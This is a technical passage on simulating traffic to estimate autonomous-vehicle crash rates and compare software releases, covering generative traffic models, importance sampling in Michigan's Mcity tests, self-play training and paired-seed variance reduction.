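InfGen, a simulator from the University of Texas at Austin, addresses the same problem with next-token prediction, the method behind language models. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl, 2025) represents recorded traffic as a sequence of symbols. Some symbols stand for half-second movements, others for positions and headings, and a few control symbols mark whether to keep, remove or add an agent.

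For each half second of simulation, InfGen first selects a movement for each agent and marks the agent as staying or leaving. It then adds new agents one at a time, selecting a heading and a position on a grid around the ego vehicle for each, based on the agents already there. When it outputs the "begin motion" symbol instead of adding another agent, the next half second starts.

Yang and colleagues simulated 30 seconds of traffic from about one second of log. They compared InfGen with SMART and CAT-K, two models that move the original agents realistically but do not create new ones. With SMART and CAT-K, the street around the ego vehicle gradually emptied. The number of agents differed from the logs by an average of 8.1 with InfGen, 12.0 with SMART and 12.2 with CAT-K, and InfGen's error grew about half as fast as theirs.

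The overall realism scores, where higher is better, hardly reflected this difference. InfGen scored 0.661, CAT-K 0.658 and SMART 0.652. A score based only on movement can be high even when the street is empty. When Yang and colleagues stopped InfGen from adding or removing agents and graded only movement, it scored 0.743, the same as SMART.

Yang and colleagues consider trips of more than five minutes realistic but did not test any, mainly because of the maps. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they used the dataset's original maps, and the ego vehicle often drove off the edge of the map within 30 seconds.

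### RosettaSim and the choice of comparison

RosettaSim, a simulator from the University of Hong Kong, uses an actual language model. In *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) noticed that movements in traffic, like words, include a few that are very common, such as standing still or cruising, and a great many that are rare. They therefore took a small language model already trained on text and trained it to continue traffic scenes. It scored 0.766 on a standard eight-second test, only slightly above SMART's 0.763. They attribute 37% of this gain to the training on text and the rest to the model's design.

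Xiao and colleagues' criticism of how researchers grade long simulations matters more for testing. Tan and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, compared simulated traffic with statistics from an entire dataset. Xiao and colleagues object that this ignores differences between situations. Speeds on a fast road should not match an average taken mostly from slow streets. In an extreme case, a simulator could have cars crawl along motorways and race through side streets, and its overall histogram of speeds might still look right.

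The second weakness of Yang and colleagues' scoring is that it rewards each simulated value according to how common that value is in the logs. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, vehicle placements fall into five distance ranges, and 69% of the logged vehicles are in the most common one. A simulator that put every vehicle in that range would receive an average likelihood (geometric mean) of 0.69, while a perfect simulator, which reproduced all five ranges in the right proportions, would receive only 0.42. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it compares whole histograms, but the first weakness still applies to Tan and colleagues' results.

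Xiao and colleagues address this by comparing each piece of simulated traffic with similar real traffic. They divide a simulation into short segments and use a neural network to convert each simulated and logged segment into a list of numbers that describes its agents and road layout. They then retrieve the logged segments with the most similar numbers and use them as the reference.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on eight-second simulations, where they could check it against the more reliable standard score. The original agents are still present in these short simulations, so the standard score can compare each one with its own recorded movements. The researchers generated 63 sets of simulations from SMART and CAT-K by varying the randomness. The retrieval-based scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the standard scores, compared with 0.74 for scores based on the whole dataset. For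 measures of speed and acceleration, the whole-dataset scores were negatively correlated with the standard scores, so less realistic motion tended to score better.

This is good evidence that context matters, but it comes from eight-second simulations by only two models. Nobody can repeat the check at 30 seconds or five minutes, because the standard score no longer works once the original agents have gone.

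Retrieval also has a weakness, because as a simulated street empties, the method compares it with emptier and emptier real streets. Xiao and colleagues saw the scores for agents entering and leaving improve over time in SMART and CAT-K, even as the simulations deteriorated. They therefore score entries and exits against the whole dataset and use retrieval only for behaviour. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, so a good result on one cannot make up for a very poor result on the other.

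| 30-second simulations (higher is better) | Adds agents | Traffic flow | Behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfGen | Yes | 0.764 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.719 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
| SMART | No | 0.718 | 0.760 | 0.738 |
| RosettaSim | Yes | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

SMART and CAT-K have the best behaviour scores, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to their emptier streets, where there are fewer cars to collide with. Both scored 0.96 on collisions, compared with 0.88 for RosettaSim and 0.85 for InfGen. Fuller streets put SceneDiffuser++ at the same disadvantage when Tan and colleagues compared it with models that add no agents.

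InfGen comes last here, although it came first in Yang and colleagues' own evaluation. Each team ranked its own simulator first, using a score it had designed or adapted. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) calls for standard tests over longer periods, with clear rules for handling invalid states. Until researchers agree on such a test, a claim that one simulator is more realistic than another means little without the details of the comparison.

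RosettaSim also has a setting that makes traffic denser or lighter. This is useful for testing a planner at rush hour and late at night, but it means the user partly determines how many cars are on the street. A developer who wants a rate per mile has to match the setting to traffic on the real street at the relevant time of day.

### Generating what the sensors receive

SceneDiffuser++, InfGen and RosettaSim represent road users as boxes on a map. This is enough to test a planner that receives exact positions, but it leaves out perception errors, such as failing to detect a cyclist in low sunlight. Testing the complete software requires a simulator that produces sensor data.

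The Waymo World Model does this for cameras and lidar. It is based on Genie 3, which learned from a very large collection of videos and can therefore depict a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce matching lidar data. Engineers can control a simulation by specifying how the ego vehicle drives, by laying out the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing the weather and time of day in words.

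The first kind of control is important for trips because reconstructions of a recorded street, such as those made by Gaussian splatting, break down when the ego vehicle takes a very different route. Waymo's model generates the missing scenery. In one of the company's examples, a simulation begins as a real event and continues with generated images as the ego vehicle avoids a car driving the wrong way. Waymo published videos but no measurements of realism, so outsiders cannot tell how often the software would react differently to generated images than to real ones.

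Realistic images do not guarantee realistic traffic. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) describes a system that generates video for seven cameras, but the cars in it still move according to IDM. Other systems generate the traffic as part of the video. In *HorizonDrive* (2026), a planner chooses a path from the latest generated image, and the model generates the next image from that path, so errors by the planner and the video model compound. The developers report that roads and vehicles remain coherent, but their evidence for the closed-loop simulation is a set of example images.

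The most complete published system is Baidu's, which *Apollo World* (2026) introduced in November. It combines a traffic model that moves boxes with one that turns them into camera and lidar data. The driving software, which is the same as in Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, receives an origin and a destination and drives the whole way without a reset between encounters. The examples include four routes from a hotel at Hong Kong's airport and simulations of the same road with light, medium and heavy traffic.

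Baidu adds new agents on side roads or behind obstacles. This avoids a fault in SceneDiffuser++, where a car can suddenly appear on a stretch of road that the sensors have just shown to be empty. About 2.3% of Baidu's new vehicles still overlap another road user when they appear, and between 3% and 4% of the moving ones face the wrong way for their lane. Some of these cases may come from errors in the map or from real drivers on the wrong side of the road, but *Apollo World* gives no figures for recorded traffic for comparison.

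The system also checks every movement the traffic model proposes. If an agent is about to collide with something or leave the road, a simple planner takes over and looks for a better movement. This keeps a long simulation stable. But real drivers cause collisions, so a safeguard that corrects simulated drivers' mistakes could make the software under test look safer than it is. None of these systems solves the separate problem of calibrating how often simulated drivers crash.

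Baidu's own results depend heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves. In scenes with dense interactions, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 3.8% with the default agents, 2.1% with the most cautious ones and 15.6% with the most aggressive. Changing only the agents could therefore change the measured collision rate sevenfold. *Apollo World* does not establish which setting best matches the drivers of any real city. It also acknowledges that Baidu still lacks a reliable way to grade the simulated drives, and in particular to tell the software's mistakes from unrealistic behaviour by the agents around it.

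## Estimating crash rates before release: the University of Michigan's naturalistic driving simulations

In Baidu's simulator, the collision rate varied sevenfold depending on how aggressively the other vehicles drove. A simulated crash rate therefore means little unless the simulated traffic behaves like real drivers, including their mistakes. Researchers at the University of Michigan adjust their simulated drivers until the drivers crash about as often as real ones in Michigan. The researchers then add the software under test and estimate its crashes per mile.

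### How many miles a crash rate needs

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Crashes happen at random, so two tests of the same software over the same distance can give different counts. If a test produces *k* crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly ±1.96/√*k* of the estimate. An interval of ±10% therefore requires (1.96/0.1)², or about 384 crashes.

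| Crashes observed | Approximate 95% interval | Distance at one crash per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | 10 million miles |
| 100 | ±20% | 100 million miles |
| 384 | ±10% | 384 million miles |
| 10,000 | ±2% | 10 billion miles |

A test without any crashes can still put an upper limit on the crash rate. If the true rate is *r* crashes per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles with no crashes, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Software would have to drive about 3 million miles without a crash to show, at that confidence level, that it has fewer than one per million miles.

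Estimating the rate of severe crashes takes far more driving. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. Even if every death came from a separate crash, estimating that rate to within 10% would take about 30 billion miles.

Simulation can supply such distances. Waymo mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, which may be a weekly figure or a total. At one crash per million miles, 20 billion miles would contain about 20,000 crashes, and the random error would shrink to ±1.4%. But more miles do not correct errors in the simulator. If the software crashes 30% less often in simulation than on the road, the estimate will still be 30% too low.

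Carmakers can also reduce the test distance they need by testing parts of the vehicle separately. BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use the term "Approval Trap" for trying to prove safety only by driving the finished vehicle. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses about 1.1 pedestrians per 100,000. Engineers who tested only the whole car would need about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate.

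The reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 involved conditions that blinded two sensors at once, the car would fail to detect about ten times as many pedestrians. BMW's framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures.

The Michigan researchers want outside testers to be able to evaluate any company's vehicle without knowing how it works, so the testers cannot test its parts separately. The researchers reduce the distance the vehicle must drive to estimate its crash rate by making dangerous situations more frequent in simulation.

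### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

The method starts with a naturalistic driving environment, which is simulated traffic whose behaviour has the same statistics as recorded human driving. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built one for highways in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They used only recordings of highway driving in daylight on dry roads, taken from two Michigan projects in which ordinary people drove cars fitted with sensors.

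They used these recordings to count how often drivers in each situation chose each of 33 actions: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. Every simulated driver picks an action at random once a second, with probabilities based on these counts. Two drivers in the same situation can therefore act differently, as real drivers do. Over 20,000 kilometres of simulation, the distributions of speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings.

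City driving is harder to model because it has more kinds of conflict. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated Mcity, the university's test facility in Ann Arbor, which has a short urban arterial, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. For ordinary driving they used the Intelligent Driver Model with settings from two earlier studies of recorded driving, although Feng, Yan and colleagues had found that the model produced unnatural distributions of speeds and gaps on highways.

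Drivers who follow the formula do not crash, so Liu and colleagues added mistakes. At each step of the simulation, every driver has a small chance of failing, for a certain time, to notice another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. A driver who overlooks a red light may drive into crossing traffic, and one who overlooks a car in a roundabout may pull out in front of it.

The researchers then adjust the probabilities of these mistakes to match crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, which the team published in October 2026, gives the procedure. Let *R*ₖ be the real frequency of crash type *k*, and *A*ₖᵢ the frequency of that crash type that mistake *i* causes in the simulation. The researchers choose a factor *I*ᵢ for each mistake that minimises

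Σₖ |Σᵢ *A*ₖᵢ*I*ᵢ − *R*ₖ|, with each *I*ᵢ between 0.5 and 2

If a factor is 0.5, for example, drivers make that mistake half as often in the next simulation. The formula is only approximate, because halving how often drivers make a mistake doesn't exactly halve the crashes it causes. The researchers therefore rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the calculation until the crash frequencies settle.

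After this adjustment, simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The mix of crash types and locations also closely resembled Ann Arbor's. This agreement shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the simulator can predict crashes, because the researchers used the same records to set the probabilities. A stronger test would be to simulate another city and compare the result with crash records not used in the adjustment.

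Liu and colleagues also published the simulation's distributions of traffic density, speed and waiting time at lights, but they had no real data to compare them with. The simulator may therefore match the crash rate and still give the wrong travel time for a trip.

### Importance sampling

In simulated traffic with a realistic crash rate, crashes are too rare for efficient testing. Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent and gives each resulting crash less weight, so that the estimated rate stays correct on average.

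Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if simulation *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The estimated chance of a crash over *n* simulations is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *W*ᵢ*C*ᵢ, where *W*ᵢ = Πₜ *p*(*u*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / *q*(*u*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

Here *p*(*u*ₜ|*s*ₜ) is the natural probability that the other drivers take the actions *u*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, and *q*(*u*ₜ|*s*ₜ) is the probability in the altered simulation. The weight *W*ᵢ is the product of the ratios *p*/*q* over every step *t*. If the researchers leave the probabilities unchanged, every ratio is 1 and the formula gives the share of simulations with a crash.

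Suppose another driver runs a red light into the ego vehicle's path once in 100,000 crossings, and the software under test fails to avoid a crash in 20% of those cases. The true rate is 2 crashes per million crossings, so 10,000 ordinary simulated crossings would probably contain no crashes. If the researchers make red-light running 3,000 times as frequent, 10,000 crossings contain about 300 cases and 60 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 1/3,000, so the estimate is 60 × (1/3,000) / 10,000, or 2 per million. Without importance sampling, producing 60 crashes would take about 30 million crossings.

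In traffic with many vehicles, the method becomes exponentially less efficient as researchers alter more actions, so Feng, Yan and colleagues alter very few. At each moment, they estimate how likely each nearby vehicle is to take each possible action, and how likely that action is to cause a crash with the ego vehicle. They multiply the two numbers and add up the results for each vehicle. They then alter the probabilities only for the vehicle with the highest total, and the rest continue to drive naturally. This works because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, 91.5% of traffic deaths occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles.

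To estimate how likely an action is to cause a crash, the researchers use a simple driver model to guess how the software under test will respond. A poor guess makes the test less efficient, because the simulation creates situations that the software handles easily. But a poor guess does not bias the average result, as long as every action possible in natural traffic remains possible in the altered traffic.

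Feng, Yan and colleagues tested the method on two simple driving models, AV-I and AV-II, in simulated drives of 400 metres each. They ran these drives in both natural and altered traffic until the estimated crash rate was precise to within 30%.

| | AV-I | AV-II |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance per crash | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Simulations needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
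| Simulations needed in altered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | About 500-fold | About 6,000-fold |

The two kinds of traffic gave the same crash rates within this precision. For AV-II, the researchers also compared five types of crash separately, and the weighted rates matched the natural ones for each. This agreement is good evidence that the weighting works, because the crash rates from the natural simulations don't depend on it.

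The reduction varies considerably between tests. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with each of three settings, the reduction based on the average number of simulations was 240- to 385-fold for AV-I and 15,000- to 62,000-fold for AV-II. A precision of 30% is also coarse, and an interval of ±10% at 95% confidence would take about 13 times as many simulations in either kind of traffic.

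In 2023, members of the same group published a method called dense reinforcement learning in *Nature*, building on their earlier work. The simulated vehicles learn when to challenge the ego vehicle, and they train only on safety-critical moments because most driving contains nothing to learn from. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) credit this approach with making crash-rate estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. TeraSim is the group's open-source traffic simulator, which they used to extend the method from highways to city driving.

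### The Driving Intelligence Test

The group's Driving Intelligence Test applies these methods to whole drives. The software under test drives a lap of simulated Mcity, along the arterial and through intersections and roundabouts. Each lap ends when the vehicle completes it or crashes, and the next starts with different traffic.

Liu and colleagues multiply the natural probability of each dangerous mistake by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. These limits keep less common crashes, such as those at roundabouts, from taking up too much of the test. *Part I* instead gives a formula in which the altered probabilities would add up to 3,000, which cannot be right.

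The researchers tested Autoware Universe, open-source software for driverless vehicles. They gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the test covered its planning but not its ability to detect them. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing, or 16 minutes per lap. The estimated rate was 3,010 crashes per million miles, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate in the Michigan records.

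| | *TeraSim*, March 2025 | Liu and colleagues, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laps | About 6,000 | About 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware's rate relative to humans | About 2,200 times | About 1,000 times |

The two papers report the same computing time, so the later estimate may come from the same simulations after the researchers removed some laps. Liu and colleagues say they excluded laps in which the simulation or the software behaved abnormally, for example when the vehicle got stuck. This is questionable in a safety test because a stuck vehicle can cause a crash on a real street.

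The change in the human rate affected the comparison even more than the change in Autoware's rate, and the choice of crash data can matter more than either. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human crash rates equivalent to 2 per million miles across the United States, for police-reported crashes, and 65 per million miles in San Francisco. Autoware's rate is about 1,500 times the first figure and 46 times the second.

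*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, from October 2026, reports the same crash rate, number of laps and computing time as the May 2025 paper, so the crash rate is almost certainly the earlier result repeated, not an independent confirmation. The event-level results are new, and four of the 14 pass-or-fail verdicts changed.

#### Faults on the lap

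Liu and colleagues describe three faults that appeared during the laps. In one, another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware tried to plan a new path around the vehicle and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a short test could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

In another, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and did not slow for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. The team's event-level tests were enough to find this fault without full laps. In tests of vehicles merging into a roundabout, Autoware crashed in 102 of 222 runs.

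In the remaining fault, Autoware stopped during a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

Sun and colleagues give a better example of what a continuous drive can add. A car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a complete stop. After the other car left, Autoware accelerated very slowly, and a driver behind ran into it. In *Part II*, Autoware passed the event-level cut-in test without a collision, although it overreacted in about 81% of cases. That test ends once Autoware can no longer collide with the car cutting in, so it cannot include a later collision from behind.

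The group also tested real vehicles at Mcity. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among virtual vehicles, and the researchers observed various crashes like those in simulation but did not report a rate. This setup tests whether the simulated car moves like the real one, but it uses the same simulated traffic. The researchers also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 in ten event-level cases with a dummy car or a dummy child. It passed all ten, but that is far too few cases to estimate a crash rate.

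### What "unbiased" means

The Michigan papers describe their crash rate estimates as unbiased. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the crash rate as the probability of a crash when traffic follows the naturalistic distribution *p*, so an unbiased estimate equals that probability on average. Because *p* describes simulated traffic, an unbiased estimate can still differ from the crash rate on real roads.

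For example, the simulated highway drivers of 2021 never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking among their 31 levels of acceleration. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 30 metres per second (67 mph), 20 metres behind, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared after a one-second delay. If the car ahead brakes at 4, the ego vehicle stops safely. If the car ahead brakes at 7, as a real car can in an emergency, the ego vehicle hits it at a relative speed of 7 metres per second (16 mph). The simulation never produces this crash, and importance sampling cannot restore it, because multiplying a probability of zero by 3,000 still gives zero.

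The city simulation also leaves out some kinds of human error, because its simulated drivers err only by overlooking things. *Part I* cites an analysis of US crashes that attributes 41% to failures to recognise a danger and 33% to poor decisions, such as misjudging a gap. Unlike a driver who has overlooked the other car, one who misjudges a gap can still see it and may brake at the last moment.

The test also covers only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather. Li, Cao and colleagues warn that many simulators vary conditions such as grip, visibility and braking delay independently, so the most dangerous combinations rarely occur in simulation. Such a simulator can match overall statistics and still miss fatal crashes.

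#### The same human crash rate, a different result

A simulator that matches the human crash rate can also still be wrong about how often drivers make mistakes that others prevent from becoming crashes. For example, two simulators could both produce 3 human crashes per million miles. In simulator A, drivers make 30 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and the other driver fails to avoid a crash 10% of the time. In simulator B, drivers make 300 such mistakes, and the other driver fails only 1% of the time.

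| Per million miles | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by other drivers | 30 | 300 |
| Crashes if a human responds | 3 | 3 |
| Crashes if the software responds and fails in 5% of cases | 1.5 | 15 |

The same software appears twice as safe as a human in one simulator and five times as dangerous in the other. Researchers cannot tell from crash records which simulator is right, because both match those records. They would also have to compare near misses, and the Michigan papers report no such comparison for the city simulation.

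#### Faults that the stand-in does not have

The simulation could also miss faults because a simple driver model stands in for the software. Suppose AV-II had a hidden fault that caused one extra crash per million miles in situations this model handles easily. The simulation would not make those situations more frequent, and the 23,200 simulations of AV-II cover only about 5,800 miles, so the test would have a 0.6% chance of encountering the fault.

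In the other 99.4% of tests, the estimate would stay near 0.65 crashes per million miles, although the true rate would be 1.65. In the rare test that encountered the fault, a single crash with a weight close to 1 would raise the estimate to more than 170 per million. The method would still be unbiased, because the average over many tests would be correct. But a developer normally runs one test, which would probably give a precise-looking estimate that was less than half the true rate.

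Running some of the simulations in natural traffic would help find faults as common as Autoware's. But a tester would need 3 million miles of natural traffic to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that causes one crash per million miles. Feng, Yan and colleagues suggest improving the stand-in with results from earlier versions of the software, but a new release may have new faults.

### Weights over a long trip

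Importance sampling becomes less reliable as trips get longer, because a trip's weight is the product of one factor for each altered moment. In the 2021 experiment, the simulation altered another driver's action about 5.4 times per mile for AV-II, or about 27 times in a five-mile trip.

Suppose the simulation raises the chance of a dangerous action at each of these moments from 0.1% to 10%. The trip's weight then falls to a hundredth of its previous value each time the action happens and rises by 11% each time it does not. If two trips end in identical crashes, but the ego vehicle survived one earlier dangerous action in the first trip and none in the second, the second crash counts about 100 times as much. A few crashes with large weights can therefore dominate the estimate.

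This problem already appears in short simulations. In altered traffic, AV-II crashed in 4.6% of its 400-metre simulations, or about 1,070 of 23,200. If the crashes had all been weighted equally, the estimate would have been precise to within about 5%. It was actually precise to within 30%, so the 1,070 crashes provided about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones.

Unequal weights also make ordinary trip statistics less precise. With the probabilities above, 1,000 five-mile trips in altered traffic would give about as much information about average travel time as 61 trips in natural traffic. If each trip lasted 100 altered moments, or roughly 18 miles, it would take about 31,000 trips to match one in natural traffic. Travel time and completion rates do not depend on rare events, so developers should measure them in natural traffic and use altered traffic only for crashes.

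The Michigan researchers limit the problem by keeping each test short. Their highway tests cover 400 metres, and the city test restarts after every lap. A developer could also run a longer trip and ignore the weights of actions from several minutes earlier. That would be accurate only if those actions no longer affected the drive, which is not always true on a whole trip.

*Part II* acknowledges that simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods remains difficult. A lap of Mcity is more varied than a single event because it includes several kinds of junction in succession. But the route is always the same, and the software does not have to choose between streets or pick up a passenger. An estimate for a robotaxi service would need routes, traffic and crash records from the city where it operates.

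### GIGAFLOW's years between incidents

Apple researchers achieved a strong safety record in simulation without matching the simulated traffic to real drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) introduced GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which driving software learns by trial and error among copies of itself. The simulator can generate 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The software trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of this driving, without any examples of human driving.

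In simulation, the trained system drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the distance as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The two figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h.

| Software | Incidents per million miles | Other drivers in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware, city | 3,010 | Adjusted to Michigan crash records |
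| AV-II, highway | 0.65 | Matched to recorded highway driving |
| GIGAFLOW | About 0.5 | Copies of the same software |

GIGAFLOW's crash rate is about a sixth of the human rate in Michigan, but its software would not necessarily be six times as safe on a Michigan street, because the other vehicles in its simulation don't drive like Michigan drivers. As with SceneDiffuser++, the software benefits from driving among copies of itself. When two copies meet at a narrow gap, both have learned from the same training how such vehicles behave there.

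Different reward settings make some copies drive differently from others, so the software has to cope with a range of styles. But the researchers did not adjust the frequency of each style or mistake to match real traffic, so the simulated rate measures how well the software drives among GIGAFLOW's simulated population.

*SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for software trained this way. Software that maximises its reward among copies of itself may behave in ways that people do not expect, and may fail to coordinate with them safely. For example, it might learn to merge into very small gaps because the copy behind always makes room, which a human driver might not do.

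Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the software in recorded scenes with human drivers, where it did better than earlier systems on three benchmarks. This is evidence that some of its skill carries over to human traffic. However, the benchmarks do not provide a crash rate per mile, and good results on them do not justify using the 17.5 simulated years to predict performance on real roads.

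Other researchers have had difficulty reproducing GIGAFLOW's result. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes how a team that hopes to deploy the software in Tartu, Estonia, tried to do so with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator. Their models did not perform as well as GIGAFLOW, and the team examined where the models failed and how their driving differed from people's.

A developer could run GIGAFLOW's software in simulated traffic like Michigan's and estimate its crash rate there. The estimate would depend on how well that traffic represented human mistakes, but the traffic would at least include drivers who overlook a red light.

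## Comparing releases with each other and software with human drivers

Choosing between two releases is easier than predicting the crash rate of either, because only the difference between their rates matters. A simulator can get that difference right even if it gets both rates wrong.

### When a simulator's error cancels

Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the collision rates of an old and a new release on the road, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the errors that the simulator adds to them. The simulated difference is then

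(*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

If the simulator's errors for the two releases are equal, they cancel in the difference between the collision rates. Errors can also be proportional to the rate. Suppose the old release has 5 collisions per million miles on the road, the new one has 4, and the simulator produces 70% of the real collisions. The simulated rates are 3.5 and 2.8, so the new release correctly appears 20% safer, but the simulated difference is 0.7 collisions per million miles instead of 1.

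The error does not cancel when one release depends more than the other on something the simulator gets wrong. For example, suppose simulated drivers yield too readily. The old release waits for a comfortable gap and makes 100 tight merges per million miles. The new release is more assertive and makes 1,000. On the road, the other driver refuses to make room in 20% of tight merges, but in the simulator the other driver refuses in only 5%. Each refusal has a 1% chance of ending in a collision. The new release has fewer collisions of other kinds because it spends less time stopped at the end of merge lanes, where other cars can hit it from behind.

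| Collisions per million miles | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| In tight merges, on the road | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| In tight merges, in simulation | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| All others, in both | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Total on the road | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Total in simulation | 4.05 | 3.5 |

In simulation, the new release has 14% fewer collisions than the old one, but on the road it has 19% more. Its simulated trips would also be too short, because it would complete merges that real drivers would have blocked.

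A developer can check how much a ranking depends on such an assumption by varying it. In this example, the two releases are equally safe if drivers refuse to make room in about 11% of tight merges. Recordings of real merges may show whether the true figure is above or below 11%, even if they cannot establish it exactly. Baidu's simulator has a setting for how aggressively the agents drive, so its engineers could compare two releases at each level of aggressiveness.

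A traffic model's error can vary considerably with the software that drives through it. Tan and colleagues ran traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model with three different planners and measured how far the share of agents in a collision diverged from the logs. The divergence was 0.37 when the Intelligent Driver Model also drove the ego vehicle, 0.30 with SceneDiffuser++ and 0.10 with SceneDiffuser. Because a divergence doesn't show whether the simulation had too many collisions or too few, we can't tell from these figures which planner had an advantage in this traffic. Two successive releases usually resemble each other more than these planners do, so the traffic model's error probably differs less between them.

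Training software in the simulator can make the simulator's errors affect releases less equally. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out in front of them, software that trains in the simulator learns to pull out. A newer release with more of this training will benefit more from the error than the release it would replace. Developers can reduce this problem by testing releases with a traffic model that wasn't used to train them.

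### Paired trips

Even if the errors cancel, chance can hide a small difference. Suppose trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a developer wants to estimate the difference between two releases' average times with a standard error of 0.1 minute, which gives a 95% interval of about ±12 seconds. If each release drives *n* separate trips, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/*n*), so each release needs 2 × 10² / 0.1², or 20,000 trips.

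Much of this variation has nothing to do with the software, because some trips are longer than others or take place in heavier traffic. A developer can remove it by running the releases in pairs, with the same start, route and random seed. The seed is the number from which a simulator generates its random choices, such as when each car appears. This method is called common random numbers. For each pair, the developer subtracts one trip time from the other, then averages the differences. If *σ* is the standard deviation of each release's trip times and *ρ* the correlation between paired times, the standard error over *n* pairs is

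*σ* × √(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The saving therefore depends on the correlation, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows for simulations of an economy.

| Correlation between paired trip times | Trips needed per release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 200 |

For separate trips, a developer can find out how much pairing has helped from the paired runs alone. Pairing does not change how much each release's own trip times vary, so the developer can use those runs to calculate what the standard error would have been without pairing. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) is too pessimistic about such trips when it says that the only way to find out is to repeat the simulations without pairing.

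Fixing the route also excludes the effects, good or bad, of the software's route choices. If the new release plans routes differently, the developer should fix only the start and the destination.

#### Keeping the random numbers aligned

Using the same seed for both releases does not keep their runs comparable if the simulator takes all its random numbers from a single sequence. Suppose the new release reaches a crossing two seconds later than the old one and meets a pedestrian whom the old release had already passed. The simulator uses the next random number to decide whether the pedestrian steps out, whereas in the old release's run that number decided how fast a car around the corner was going. Every later choice receives a different number, so the two runs have little more in common than runs with different seeds.

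*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations of vaccination, where a change in who gets infected shifts the random numbers for everything that follows. Its solution is to derive each random number from a label for the event that number decides. In a driving simulator, the label might be "third car to reach the north side of junction 12". An extra pedestrian at one crossing would then leave the random choices at other junctions unchanged.

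This is harder with a model like SceneDiffuser++, which starts from random noise for the whole table of agents instead of making a separate random choice for each event. The same car may be in row 40 in one run and row 52 in the other, so identical noise affects different cars.

### How paired trips diverge

Even with perfectly aligned random numbers, the correlation weakens over a long trip. If the new release reaches a traffic light two seconds later and just misses the green, it may reach the next junction 45 seconds after the old release did. It then encounters different traffic there and for the rest of the trip.

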